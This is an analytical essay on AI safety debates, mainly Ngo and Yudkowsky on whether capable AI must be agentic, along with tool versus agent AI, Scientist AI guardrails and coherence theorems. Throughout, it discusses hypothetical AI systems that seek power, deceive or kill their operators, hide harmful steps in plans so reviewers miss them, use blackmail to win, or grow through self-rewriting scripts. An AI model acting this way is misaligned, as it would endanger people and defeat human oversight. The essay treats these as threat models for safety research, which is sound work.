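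If driving red cars stands for scientific research and driving blue cars for outmanoeuvring people, the argument depends on how much the two activities share. Yudkowsky's evidence came mostly from human evolution. Humans have a part of the brain for vision but none for designing cars, yet they can design cars. Natural selection favoured chipping flint handaxes and scheming against other people, and the genes that helped with these also let humans build nuclear power stations, a skill that was never selected for. He also pointed to GPT-3, which had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than even he had argued for in an earlier debate.

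Like premise 3, the red-car claim is about the first systems that training finds, not all possible ones. Yudkowsky said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. But a hard problem contains many subproblems, and one coherent set of patterns that helps with all of them is often easier to find than a separate solution to each. The first system to drive red cars is therefore likely to drive blue ones too.

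Yudkowsky thought that people who don't know what proving a theorem involves will underestimate how much it overlaps with other skills. Ngo replied that ignorance can also lead people to lump abilities together because humans happen to have them all. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears and the brain areas behind them would be too quick to assume that anything that can see can also hear. Since ignorance can bias people either way, looking at particular tasks is a better guide.

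Yudkowsky conceded most about mathematics. He said that human mathematicians pursue goals, such as proving a smaller theorem on the way to a larger one, but that a program could combine memorised patterns with an outer search like that of DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, which might not need to reflect on itself. He thought it plausible that developers could much more easily make such a program superhuman at formal proofs without making it agentic. Recent AI mathematics provides a test of this view.

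Yudkowsky considered science more dangerous than mathematics for three reasons. First, people have to understand and judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. Second, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and so has to model it. Third, designing an experiment means searching for a set-up that will have particular consequences, which is a kind of planning. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would not have to design experiments. Yudkowsky accepted that this might be safer than active science, but he saw no pivotal act that such an AI could perform.

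Protein folding gives Ngo's side a better example than mathematics. Yudkowsky recalled arguing in 2008 that a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. He admitted that he could not have foreseen that AlphaFold 2, another DeepMind system, would do it by 2021 with less general intelligence than a human. Some people had doubted that even a superintelligence could do this, yet it needed only a specialised system. The example shows that people are poor judges of how much generality a task requires, but it doesn't show that other scientific problems can also be solved by specialised systems.

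Ngo also suggested that an AI could lack an important skill because its training never rewarded it. His example was an agent trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might reason very well over that period but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because it had never learned to use long-term memory. Yudkowsky considered such limits a sensible precaution but doubted they would hold. As he remembered it, a language model called Transformer-XL was trained on passages of about 380 tokens, or pieces of words, and then handled about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by this tenfold increase, and Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised by a hundredfold one.

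In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed an earlier case where something unexpected came first. Yudkowsky's early forecasts had emphasised recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself, but powerful AI arrived through large amounts of computing power instead. He maintained that his argument was still true of self-improvement, and that something else had happened sooner. Ngo replied that the case for disaster from consequentialism also assumes that nothing will happen sooner to make it less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed that it does, but saw no reason to expect the next surprise to be the particular one Ngo needed.

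Ngo seems right that the red-car argument is vulnerable here. Surprises in AI development could disprove a claim about what developers will build first, even though they wouldn't disprove a claim about what is possible.

### Plans that acquire resources

Wentworth's argument in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* is about the list of possible plans, so it doesn't depend on which skills overlap. According to Raemon, who wrote up the conversation, Wentworth expects most workable plans to acquire resources in hostile ways because a process that pursues whatever works takes little information to specify, while human values take a great deal. Far more workable plans will therefore ignore human values than respect them.

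Wentworth thinks the space of plans is so large that most don't work at all, and that most of those that do work involve seeking power. He thinks people instead picture an AI producing 100 plans, of which perhaps half are reasonable. Making the AI honest wouldn't remove the difficulty, because it would still have to find one of the rare plans that are both effective and harmless. Raemon worried that training the AI to give only reasonable-looking plans might make things worse, by favouring plans whose flaws are hidden.

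However, the meaning of "most" depends on the baseline, just as a number of bits does. The plans that a model trained on medical research tends to write differ greatly from the set of all plans that anyone could write down. Acquiring resources is also often harmless. A clinical trial needs money, laboratories and volunteers, and researchers can get the money by applying for a grant. Wentworth's conclusion requires that plans acquire resources in hostile ways, and the shortage of information about human values supports this only where nothing else, such as the model's training data, already favours ordinary methods. Theorems about power-seeking make a related claim precise for idealised agents.

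One reader of the dialogue defended Wentworth by considering what a person would do. Someone told to win at chess by any means would buy a copy of Stockfish rather than study the game. Someone told to beat the best program in the world would start by raising money. The reader proposed asking, for any task, whether it is easier to solve it directly with safe methods and existing resources or to seek power first. Solving it directly is easier if there are enough resources at the start and a clear path to a solution. The reader thought tasks worth doing would seldom meet these conditions, but developers have some control over the starting resources because they decide what equipment, money and data an AI is given.

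### Where on the list does the danger begin?

Ngo answered Wentworth with a list of tasks ranging from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. He agreed that highly agentic systems would do many of them better, but argued that a system can do some of them very well without being highly agentic, so selecting for good performance won't necessarily produce an agent.

One reader had told him that safety depends on a task's isolation from the real world as well as its difficulty, and the Shakespearean poem shows that the two can vary independently. Writing a poem requires no power over anything, but people have to judge the result. Unlike a proof checker, they can be persuaded to rave about a mediocre poem, which might be easier than writing a great one.

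Isolation depends on what the AI knows as well as on the task. Another reader imagined asking an AI with wide knowledge of the world for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. The AI's first instruction is to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that his opponent knows about an affair he had there, and loses on purpose. An ordinary chess program would never find this plan, because it searches only legal moves.

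A third reader turned this into two conditions for using an AI safely. The AI's environment must be simple enough for people to state exactly what they want, and the AI must be unable to infer that a larger world exists. Ordinary chess programs meet both conditions, but a broadly trained language model fails the second because its training text describes the larger world in detail. Its isolation must therefore come from limits on what it can do or is inclined to do. As an alternative, the reader proposed using only plans that people can verify without carrying them out.

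Building a billion-dollar company, one of the tasks on Ngo's list, shows that a task's wording can matter more than its apparent size. One reader suggested that a specialised program that traded shares very well might build such a company without being dangerous. The reader thought a dangerous system would probably be needed if the company had to make a real product in an established industry with strong competitors, because learning to outwit competitors is close to learning to outwit people in general. Someone else said the easiest method was probably to start a modest software firm and then cause hyperinflation, which would raise the firm's nominal value.

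Ngo also hoped that AI would have a comparative advantage in science over seizing power. In the 2021 dialogue, he gave further reasons why human history may be misleading here. Humans evolved with bodies they had to keep alive every day, in groups that rewarded power. They also pass on very little knowledge through their genes, so each person has to learn about the world from scratch, which favours general learning over built-in skill. Yudkowsky agreed that this had made humans more agentic than they would otherwise have been. These pressures are all weaker for a neural network trained on mathematics or scientific data.

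Yudkowsky accepted that it might well be easier to make an AI as good as Einstein at science than one equally good at taking over the world. He thought that people who didn't understand what the two have in common would overestimate the difference in difficulty. He cited the mathematician John von Neumann, who applied his intelligence to politics as well as technical work. But von Neumann was human and had the evolutionary history Ngo was describing, so he is weak evidence about a system that lacks it.

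Ngo remarked that humans took over the planet before settling the Riemann hypothesis, but a reader pointed out that humans may have been less interested in the hypothesis. A fairer test would imagine histories in which humanity's main goal was proving the hypothesis and others in which it was taking over the planet, then compare how soon people reached each goal. Nobody can run that test, but developers can run an equivalent one on AI by giving a model both scientific problems and contests against people and comparing its progress on each.

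The comparison could still undermine Ngo's argument. He thought it was an open question whether solving alignment is harder for an AI than killing everyone. Another participant replied that killing everyone should be easy, because people survive only within a narrow range of temperatures, pressures and atmospheres, and need food they can digest. If conflict requires less skill than science, an AI could be much worse at conflict than at science and still be dangerous.

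### What a general agent must know about its world

A theorem in *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens et al., 2025) makes one part of this debate precise. It applies to an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent's goal is to reach a series of subgoals in order, or to complete any one of several such series. The goal's depth, *n*, is the number of subgoals in the longest series.

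The agent may fall short of optimal by a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any policy could achieve. Let *P* be the true probability that some action leads from one given state to another. Anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate *P̂* of this probability from its choices alone, with an error of at most

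|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the proof, the agent will take the action *n* − 1 times from the same starting state, and must first predict whether it will reach the target state at most *k* times or more than *k* times. One of these predictions has at least an even chance of being right, so the one the agent chooses must have a chance of at least (1 − δ)/2. As *k* rises from zero, the agent eventually switches from predicting "more" to predicting "at most". At that point *k* can't be far from the average number of successes, so dividing *k* by *n* − 1 gives the estimate. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random total falls far from its average, bounds the error.

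A system can fall far short of optimal and still need a good model of its environment, provided it can handle long enough goals. If the true probability is one half, an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent on goals of depth 101 must have a model accurate to within about 7.5 percentage points. At a failure rate of 50 per cent, the limit loosens only to 10 points. An agent that achieves just a tenth of the best possible success rate on all goals up to depth 1,001 must still have a model accurate to within about 7 points.

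The exception is an agent that looks only one step ahead. At a depth of 1 the formula gives no limit, and Richens and colleagues show that such an agent can be optimal even if the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. It only needs to know which action is most likely to reach the target in the next step. If one of two actions works 20 per cent of the time, the agent will choose the other whether it works 30 or 90 per cent of the time.

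The theorem covers only agents that can handle every goal up to the given depth, which is a much stronger requirement than skill at one hard task. The "world" in the theorem is the environment the agent acts in, which for a theorem prover may consist entirely of steps in a proof. An accurate model of that environment would contain no people to deceive and no servers to take over.

A world model also doesn't give an agent a goal. In the theorem, the agent is given its goal, and if it were given the opposite one, it would use the same probabilities to pursue that. Christiano described this kind of system, which knows what its actions lead to and applies that knowledge to whatever question it receives. An accurate model that included people would make it easier to find a plan to deceive them, but the agent would still need a goal that such a plan served.

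## Whether an AI that only writes plans is safer

If knowing the consequences of actions doesn't give a system a goal, developers could perhaps build a system that uses this knowledge to search for plans but doesn't act on them. Such a plan-only system outputs plans or answers, and people decide whether to act on them. Supporters of these systems can accept that hard tasks need strong search and still reject premise 3 of the accident argument, because they deny that a system must be an agent to do that search.

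### Tools and services

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known case for this in 2012, when he criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his argument that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes for distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick the driver, because it isn't trying to get anyone to take the route.

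He described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating the action that would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action. A tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that people ask to prevent human suffering. It finds one plan to kill all humans and another to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. If the AI is a tool, people see both plans and can reject the first.

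Yudkowsky worries about the search, which is the shared first step. Only the second step makes Karnofsky's tool safer, so its safety depends on an accurate summary that people understand. Anyone would see the flaw in a plan to kill all humans, but the disguised nanomachine design would be much harder to reject.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler questioned whether developers need one powerful searcher. He noted that studies of superintelligence usually picture a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposed looking instead at how people produce AI systems, what tasks the systems perform and what they make possible, including a gradual but potentially thorough automation of human work. He called this picture Comprehensive AI Services. In his EA Global talk *Reframing superintelligence* (2018), he said that "comprehensive"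 plays the role that "general" plays in AGI, and that agents are useful products of such a technology rather than its centre. A follow-up to the 2019 report takes account of language models and includes AI research itself among the services.

On this approach, one service might propose drug molecules, another might predict their side effects, and a third might design trials. None of them would have to search over the whole project, but a person or program would have to combine their results. If people do this, the project moves at their speed. A program that did it may need the long-lasting goals that the separate services lacked.

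### The time machine

In the Ngo and Yudkowsky transcript, Ngo raises the simplest form of the plan-only proposal, an AI that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky's reply relies on a thought experiment he described shortly before.

One thought experiment involves a malfunctioning time machine that produces only outputs that will lead to more paperclips existing later. The machine has no mind and wants nothing, but if nanomachines that kill its operators would lead to the most paperclips, it will output whatever brings those nanomachines about. Yudkowsky first worked through such a case in an unpublished story about a universe that has to stay consistent when someone travels back in time. The time machine's builders die in the story, without anyone having to want them dead, because if they had lived, they would not have let the traveller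 go back or would not have kept the loop open long enough.

Yudkowsky asked why a planner with this machine's abilities would be safer if it only wrote its plans down. He said that if a superintelligence designs nanomachines, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences directly to a laboratory or a person reads and retypes them into an email, because the person is just one more link between the output and its effects.

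Ngo then compared a planner to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. The visual cortex recognises objects without choosing what to recognise for the sake of some result, and Ngo suggested that a planning system might choose its plans in a similar way. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for water that isn't wet, because a plan is a path through time towards an outcome, whatever kind of system produces it.

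The time machine shows that an output can be harmful without a mind that intends harm. But it is a poor guide to how real planners behave, because it optimizes perfectly, choosing among all its possible outputs by their actual consequences. Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence would be nowhere near as powerful, since the time machine could pick winning lottery tickets even when the draw was truly random. Ngo accepted that at the limit of capability people can say little about how a system works and have to reason from the task, but he was asking about systems just capable enough to make plans and do research that humans can't. How such a system finds its plans still matters, because a modest search among the kind of plans engineers write may never come across one that kills the operators.

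### Answers to hypothetical questions

Ngo next described a planner that takes a goal and a situation it isn't in, and outputs a plan for getting from that situation to the goal. He thought this planner differed from an agent pursuing goals in its own situation, even though both have to work out the consequences of actions. In his later summary, he said the planner does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist.

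Yudkowsky agreed that the idea made sense and that such a system would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He doubted that training would reliably produce one, because the goals of a system trained to plan for hypothetical situations might not be limited to those situations. Even if training succeeded, a plan that would kill the operators or corrupt their thinking in the hypothetical situation might do the same to the people who received it.

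He also pointed out that if people fed the planner the real world as its hypothetical situation, it would be the dangerous system everyone was worried about, without any change inside it. Soares expected readers to object that the planner would still only describe plans, whereas an agent would carry them out. Yudkowsky accepted this difference but said that the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the dangerous kind. A shell command is an instruction to a computer's operating system, and here it would pass the plan to something that executes it.

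How much safer the planner is on real problems depends on what it assumes about its readers. It might score each plan as if people will follow it to the end, much as a route planner assumes that the driver will follow the route. A plan may then still include harmful steps, such as disabling an alarm, but it won't score higher for being persuasive or for hiding those steps or its purpose. If the planner instead allows for people changing their minds halfway, a plan that hides its harmful steps will score better, because people are less likely to abandon it. Developers could create this second kind of planner by accident if they trained it on whether its plans succeeded in practice, since plans that people abandon don't succeed.

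### 99 per cent on the problem

Ngo thought a plan might have one part that cooperates with the people carrying it out and another that works against them. He didn't think the two parts differed in kind or could be cleanly separated, but he expected that one could be much larger than the other. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a Good Part and a Bad Part and hoping to keep only the good. In the time machine example, making paperclips and deceiving the people nearby are both just physical outputs that lead to paperclips.

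One of Ngo's suggestions was to let the AI output only a short, high-level description of its plan. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily write a program that safely output a high-level plan for saving the world, by having it print "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He said the danger comes from how hard the AI has to work to find the plan. People would already be following the plan if they could have thought of it themselves, so the AI must have understood a great many complicated things to find it.

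This is a good answer about finding the plan, but a short plan is still easier to read. It also lets people fill in the details themselves and omit anything they don't understand or want. But they have to be able to fill in those details, and nobody today could do that for nanomachines.

Ngo then asked whether training could lead a system to spend 99 per cent of its time on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system which designs nanomachines and spends 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never completed a thought like "if I did X, that would kill the operators".

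How much plotting 1 per cent allows depends on how much thought the design takes. If the design takes as much thought as an expert could do in 1,000 years, 1 per cent is ten years of plotting, but if it takes 100 hours, 1 per cent is one hour, which may not be enough to find a way past competent guards. Yudkowsky's reply is therefore convincing for tasks as hard as his nanomachines, but much less so for tasks only slightly beyond human ability.

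Yudkowsky again limited his claim to the training regimes that people will come up with first. Ngo also suggested comparing how much extra reward a nanoengineering AI gets from starting to model humans with how much it gets from improving at nanoengineering, which developers could try to measure. Yudkowsky returned to his point from human evolution that skills can appear without a direct reward. Even so, the comparison can help developers choose a training method. When people score plans by reading them, an AI gains directly from modelling its readers, because a plan that looks good scores as well as one that is good. It gains much less from this if a physical test or a computer does the scoring.

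### Can people check the plan?

If an AI produces a plan with 20,000 steps and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each, reviewing the whole plan takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly a month for a team of 20. The team could therefore check even a plan this long if every harmful step is recognisable by itself.

But two steps that are harmless on their own may be dangerous together, such as an order for a chemical in step 300 and a change to the ventilation in step 15,000. The plan has about 200 million pairs of steps. At one minute per pair, checking them all would take one person about 1,700 years of full-time work, and the harm might depend on three steps together. Experts don't check every pair, because they know which steps could affect each other; an engineer reviewing a bridge, for example, doesn't check how the paint affects the foundations.

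Experts can't judge whether a plan is safe just by reading it if the plan depends on science nobody knows. They can read every step of a design for an unfamiliar protein and still be unable to predict what the protein will do, so they have to run experiments. Researchers can test an ordinary drug on cells, then animals, then a few volunteers, and stop if something goes wrong, but the first test of a machine that copies itself could cause the accident they are trying to prevent.

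A machine-checkable proof avoids these difficulties. Each line is either an agreed starting point or follows, by one of a fixed set of rules, from earlier lines that it cites. A simple program can check every line without understanding the proof, so a proof of 20,000 lines needs 20,000 small checks, however clever or deceptive the system that wrote it. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, an unsettled problem in number theory. In that scenario, the non-agentic theorem prover he considered plausible might be enough to save the world.

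No known pivotal act is so easy to check. Even a correct proof guarantees only the statement that people chose to prove. For example, engineers could ask for a proof that a machine will produce a certain amount of vaccine and forget to require that it won't poison the water supply.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they will check its answers before acting on them. He also cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary may leave out a serious drawback or present a suggestion in the most attractive light. Karnofsky's second step would then fail even though the AI itself took no action.

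### The tiger and its teeth

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), an essay by Veedrac, tells a story about how a system with no aims could lead to disaster. In the story, developers think their language model is safe because it has no memory between queries, can think for the equivalent of only about ten seconds at a time, and has no wish to gather resources. A user asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

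The script is a crude agent, although the model had no goal of creating one. The model had only identified such a program as a potentially effective way to get paperclips. The user reads the script, worries that it might send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders, and doesn't run it.

Veedrac then considers what could have happened if the user had run the code. It might have crashed or ordered far too many paperclips. Or one copy of the model might have detected that the effort was badly coordinated and written code to improve it. The scripts could then have kept rewriting themselves and become a system that pursued paperclips ruthlessly, even though the model at its centre was no smarter than before.

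"Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth" argues that rules against agents don't help much, because the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, and agents are only the means by which it does harm. In its example, if the user tells a model not to call itself, it recommends using another model. If the user says that people will run a paperclip factory and want only advice, the model helps them invent self-replicating nanotechnology, which they control but which would kill everyone if they sent it the wrong string of bits. If the user restricts the model to improving existing technologies, it makes computers so much better that somebody else builds a dangerous AI.

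The last two disasters depend on what people do with the new technology, and some versions of them would be misuse. They are good reasons to worry about powerful advice, but they don't show that a plan-only system is as prone to accidents as an agent. Veedrac also concedes an important difference between the script example and an agent. The user found it easy not to run the code, which would be surprising if an intelligent agent had been trying to get it run.

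A critic commented that the essay presents an intuition as an argument, and that the idea that agency is independent of optimisation power is clearly false. The story partly supports the critic, because the model can think for only ten seconds at a time until the scripts connect its thoughts, so the agent part adds a great deal of ability. In another discussion of the essay, its author argued that agency is mainly a way of using power and not a source of it, since a dog is an agent but not very dangerous.

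A reader there objected that most highly optimised outputs are harmless. An extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood, for example, is only a number on paper. The author agreed that the measurement was safe, but thought this was because the range of possible answers was narrow. A request for a program or a factory design leaves much more room for dangerous answers.

Veedrac complains that people who worry about limited models rarely describe specific failures, and that people who think only stronger models are dangerous rarely say how strong. The essay describes a specific failure but doesn't establish how strong a model must be to cause it. The model in its story has better intuition than any human who has ever lived, so the story doesn't show whether a weaker model could do useful work without the same danger.

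### Why people would choose agents anyway

Gwern's argument is mainly about what people will choose to build. He thinks tools will lose to agents in any competition, partly because people slow tools down. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make the process more than twice as fast.

The pressure to remove the person grows as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes an hour to produce a plan and a person takes an hour to approve it. Removing the approval doubles the speed. If the AI becomes ten times faster, it takes 6 minutes while the person still takes 60, so removing the approval makes the process 11 times as fast.

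People who check an AI's choices are of little use once they can no longer tell a good choice from a bad one, and they can also make the results worse. Gwern describes chess competitions between teams of humans and programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked among moves the programs suggested. By around 2007, teams increasingly won because the humans on the other side made mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

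Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools. A system that chooses its own experiments can concentrate on what it doesn't yet know, just as researchers can often stop a medical trial early when they analyse the results as they arrive. He adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can stop acting where acting doesn't help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop. It also compares only performance, and an agent that performs better may still cause more accidents.

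His examples of useful "actions" include a neural network choosing which part of an image to examine most closely, which is agency only in a very broad sense. A network can do this without pursuing any goal in the outside world, so the benefits of such choices don't show that useful AI must be agent-like in the way premise 3 requires.

Neither of Gwern's arguments shows that a tool can't solve the hardest problems. If a tool took ten years to find a cure for cancer that an agent could have found in one year, it would still have solved the problem. But speed matters for premise 3, which is about the *first* systems that can do the work. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Developers already sell AI agents that write and run code without a person approving every step, as one would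 expect from his economic argument.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of planning how to change it. One part of the system produces theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both take account of uncertainty, so the system shouldn't become confident in one theory while others explain the data nearly as well.

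For example, some laboratory mice fall ill after receiving a new drug. The system might give a 60 per cent probability to the theory that the drug is toxic and 40 per cent to the theory that the food was contaminated. Suppose the next mouse, given clean food, has a 50 per cent chance of falling ill under the first theory and a 2 per cent chance under the second. The system would then put the overall chance at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 31 per cent. It bases this answer on the evidence, regardless of whether the answer pleases anyone.

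Bengio and colleagues wanted such a system to help human scientists and to act as a guardrail for AI agents, blocking any action whose estimated probability of harm was too high. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the approach.

One objection is that people can easily turn a good predictor into a planner. They could list 10,000 possible actions, ask the predictor how likely each is to cure a disease, and carry out the one with the highest probability. The predictor still has no goal, but the whole system searches over actions and their outcomes, as Karnofsky's tool and agent both do in their first step. If the system repeats this after every new result, it becomes an agent.

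This objection applies less to a guardrail, because a guardrail only rejects actions and doesn't look for the most effective one. However, the agent it guards may be searching hard for actions that work, and some of those may be harmful ones that the predictor wrongly classifies as safe. The guardrail therefore has to be most accurate about the strange plans that a strong search finds, which are the least like its training data.

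Scientist AI offers the most protection when people can solve a problem by asking a manageable number of questions and choosing what to do themselves. If the problem requires comparing millions of actions that nobody would think to ask about, people will need to add a search over those actions, and the accident risk will again depend on how strong that search has to be.

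## How incoherent a capable system can be

A system is coherent if its choices fit together as if they served one consistent set of preferences. An incoherent system could search hard at every step and still achieve little, because one step undoes another. Yudkowsky thinks that hard tasks push a system towards coherence, which would support premise 3 of the accident argument, that the first systems able to do such tasks will be agent-like. Ngo doubts that this push is strong enough to shape the first systems above human level.

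### Apples and oranges

In the first dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo asked what it means for different parts of a system's thoughts to work well together. Yudkowsky answered with an example of the opposite. Someone trades five apples for an item on Monday, then on Tuesday trades the item for two oranges and the oranges for four apples, ending up with one apple fewer than they started with. If they start with 100 apples and keep doing this, they have four left after 96 rounds, too few to trade for the item again.

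Each trade may look reasonable by itself. But suppose each reflects a lasting preference, and let *u* be a number for how much the person values something. Then

*u*(5 apples) ≤ *u*(item) ≤ *u*(2 oranges) ≤ *u*(4 apples) < *u*(5 apples)

which is impossible, so no set of values makes all the trades sensible. The word "lasting" matters here. Someone who needed the item on Monday and had finished with it by Tuesday has in effect rented it for one apple, which isn't inconsistent at all.

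Yudkowsky claims that training which stops a system from losing apples in this way makes its many small parts consistent with one another, even if no part checks the whole. He compares this to arithmetic, where a long chain of correct reasoning about numbers ends in a true statement about numbers, even though nothing in the reasoner's head checks each step against all the numbers. He also sees coherence in a cat that crosses a room without tripping over itself.

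Ngo asked how much of the danger comes from a system explicitly reasoning about its utility function, the rule that assigns values to outcomes. Yudkowsky replied that such reasoning may come later, and that coherence starts to develop earlier, when a system has to do things so difficult that it must stop "stepping on [its] own feet".

### Plans as lasers

Soares applies the same idea to plans when he compares effective ones to lasers, a comparison he credits to Yudkowsky. The parts of a good plan work together, without the interference found in a clumsy one. The fruit trades are the simplest case of this interference, because one part of the plan gives up apples for oranges and another does the reverse. Soares argues that a plan combines many actions successfully only to the extent that it behaves as if a coherent preference governed it.

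He illustrates this with someone trying to picture a maze. The picture will match the maze only to the extent that the person draws walls in response to evidence of real walls. They may leave out a distant region because it is dark, or add a wall because believing in it is politically expedient, but any accuracy the picture has comes from using the evidence properly.

Soares says this should feel close to a tautology, and it is hard to deny that steps that undo each other achieve less. But "in so far as" sets no limit on how clumsy a plan can be. A person can get out of a maze with a bad map if its mistakes are all in parts they don't walk through. The analogy therefore gives a reason to expect better plans to be more coherent, but it doesn't show how coherent a plan for a particular task has to be.

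Coherence also doesn't determine a system's goals. A plan to vaccinate a country and a plan to rob it both need steps that work together. This is much of what worries Soares, but it also means that a coherent system can have harmless goals. A system whose top goal is to finish a report by five o'clock and then stop can be perfectly coherent. We need further assumptions about a coherent system's goals to conclude that it will seek power.

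Soares's claim, like premise 3, is about what ordinary training produces, not about every possible design. He expects training to remove clumsiness from plans just as it tends to remove false beliefs.

### What the coherence theorems prove

Yudkowsky says that a dozen mathematical "spotlights" all point at the same structure, expected utility. The best-known result is the theorem of John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent choosing among gambles with known probabilities, and it assumes four conditions:

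- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes *A* at least as much as *B*, and *B* at least as much as *C*, it likes *A* at least as much as *C*.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good to it as *B*.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers *A* to *B*, it still does when each is mixed with the same chance of some third option *C*.

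An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it gave every outcome *x* a utility *u*(*x*) and ranked gambles by their expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of *p*(*x*)·*u*(*x*) over its possible outcomes, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of *x*. For example, if an orange has utility 3, an apple 1 and getting nothing 0, then a 50% chance of an orange has expected utility 1.5, so the agent prefers it to a certain apple.

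The theorem doesn't show that an agent which breaks one of the conditions will lose anything. Supporters establish that separately with "money pumps", in which a series of offers leads such an agent to a sure loss. The fruit trades are a money pump that exploits a failure of transitivity. In his second dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky suggested an exercise of taking an agent, possibly a human, whose choices supposedly can't fit expected utility, working out how to pump money from it or offer it money that it would pass up, and repeating this a few dozen times. He thinks probability has a similar basis, because an agent will lose money unless it gives possible futures numerical weights that determine how much it spends on preparing for each.

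### Three objections to the theorems

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches maximises the function that gives 1 to world histories containing exactly those twitches and 0 to all others. Even the person losing apples is coherent if they value making those trades in that order. Shah concluded that coherence isn't enough to show that AI will have goals, not that it will lack them.

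If the AI cares only about how much fruit it ends up with, the circular trades are a mistake. It is reasonable to assume that an AI that developers train to get results will care about something much simpler than an exact sequence of movements, but the conclusion that the trades are a mistake then depends largely on that assumption. The goal-directedness measures of MacDermott and colleagues limit the problem in a similar way, by fixing which goals to consider before looking at the behaviour.

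In the first dialogue, Yudkowsky complained about people who dismiss the theorems because identifying a unique utility function would require observing infinitely many choices. He is right that we can see that an agent is losing apples without knowing its whole utility function. But this doesn't answer Shah's objection that too many utility functions fit the agent's behavior.

Ngo imagined an agent whose concept of honour leads it to turn down money. Yudkowsky replied that an observer might see honour as a means to some outcome, as a reputation for honesty can be. Ngo pointed out that people often don't think of such concepts as means to anything, and gave the instinct not to kill as an example. Yudkowsky called this a defect in people's understanding of themselves, not a departure from consequentialism. But if taking the money and refusing it can both be coherent, knowing that an AI is coherent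 isn't enough to predict which it will do.

Jaan Tallinn gave a reason why people might want the honourable agent anyway. He thought people rightly prefer other optimisers to follow rules, because this makes them easier to reason about and trust, and that people are happy to accept the resulting "competence tax". Developers might accept a less effective AI for the same reason.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. His main counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences.

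Suppose a woman has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and would still have none if the Paris salary were £1,000 lower. She isn't indifferent between the jobs, because then the pay cut would make her prefer Rome. No single utility function can describe her preferences, since it would have to give Rome the same value as both versions of the Paris job, although she prefers the better-paid one. Someone could exploit her by persuading her to swap Paris for Rome, and then Rome for Paris with lower pay, unless she follows a rule of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. With this rule, she refuses the second swap, and her preferences remain incomplete.

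John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such an agent resembles a committee whose members can each veto a change. The members could all expect to do better if they agreed in advance to give up some vetoes in return for others, and an agent that made such bargains with itself would gradually fill in its missing preferences. This route to coherence is plausible for a system that can foresee its future choices and commit to a policy, but less so for one that can't, or whose training never rewards it for doing so.

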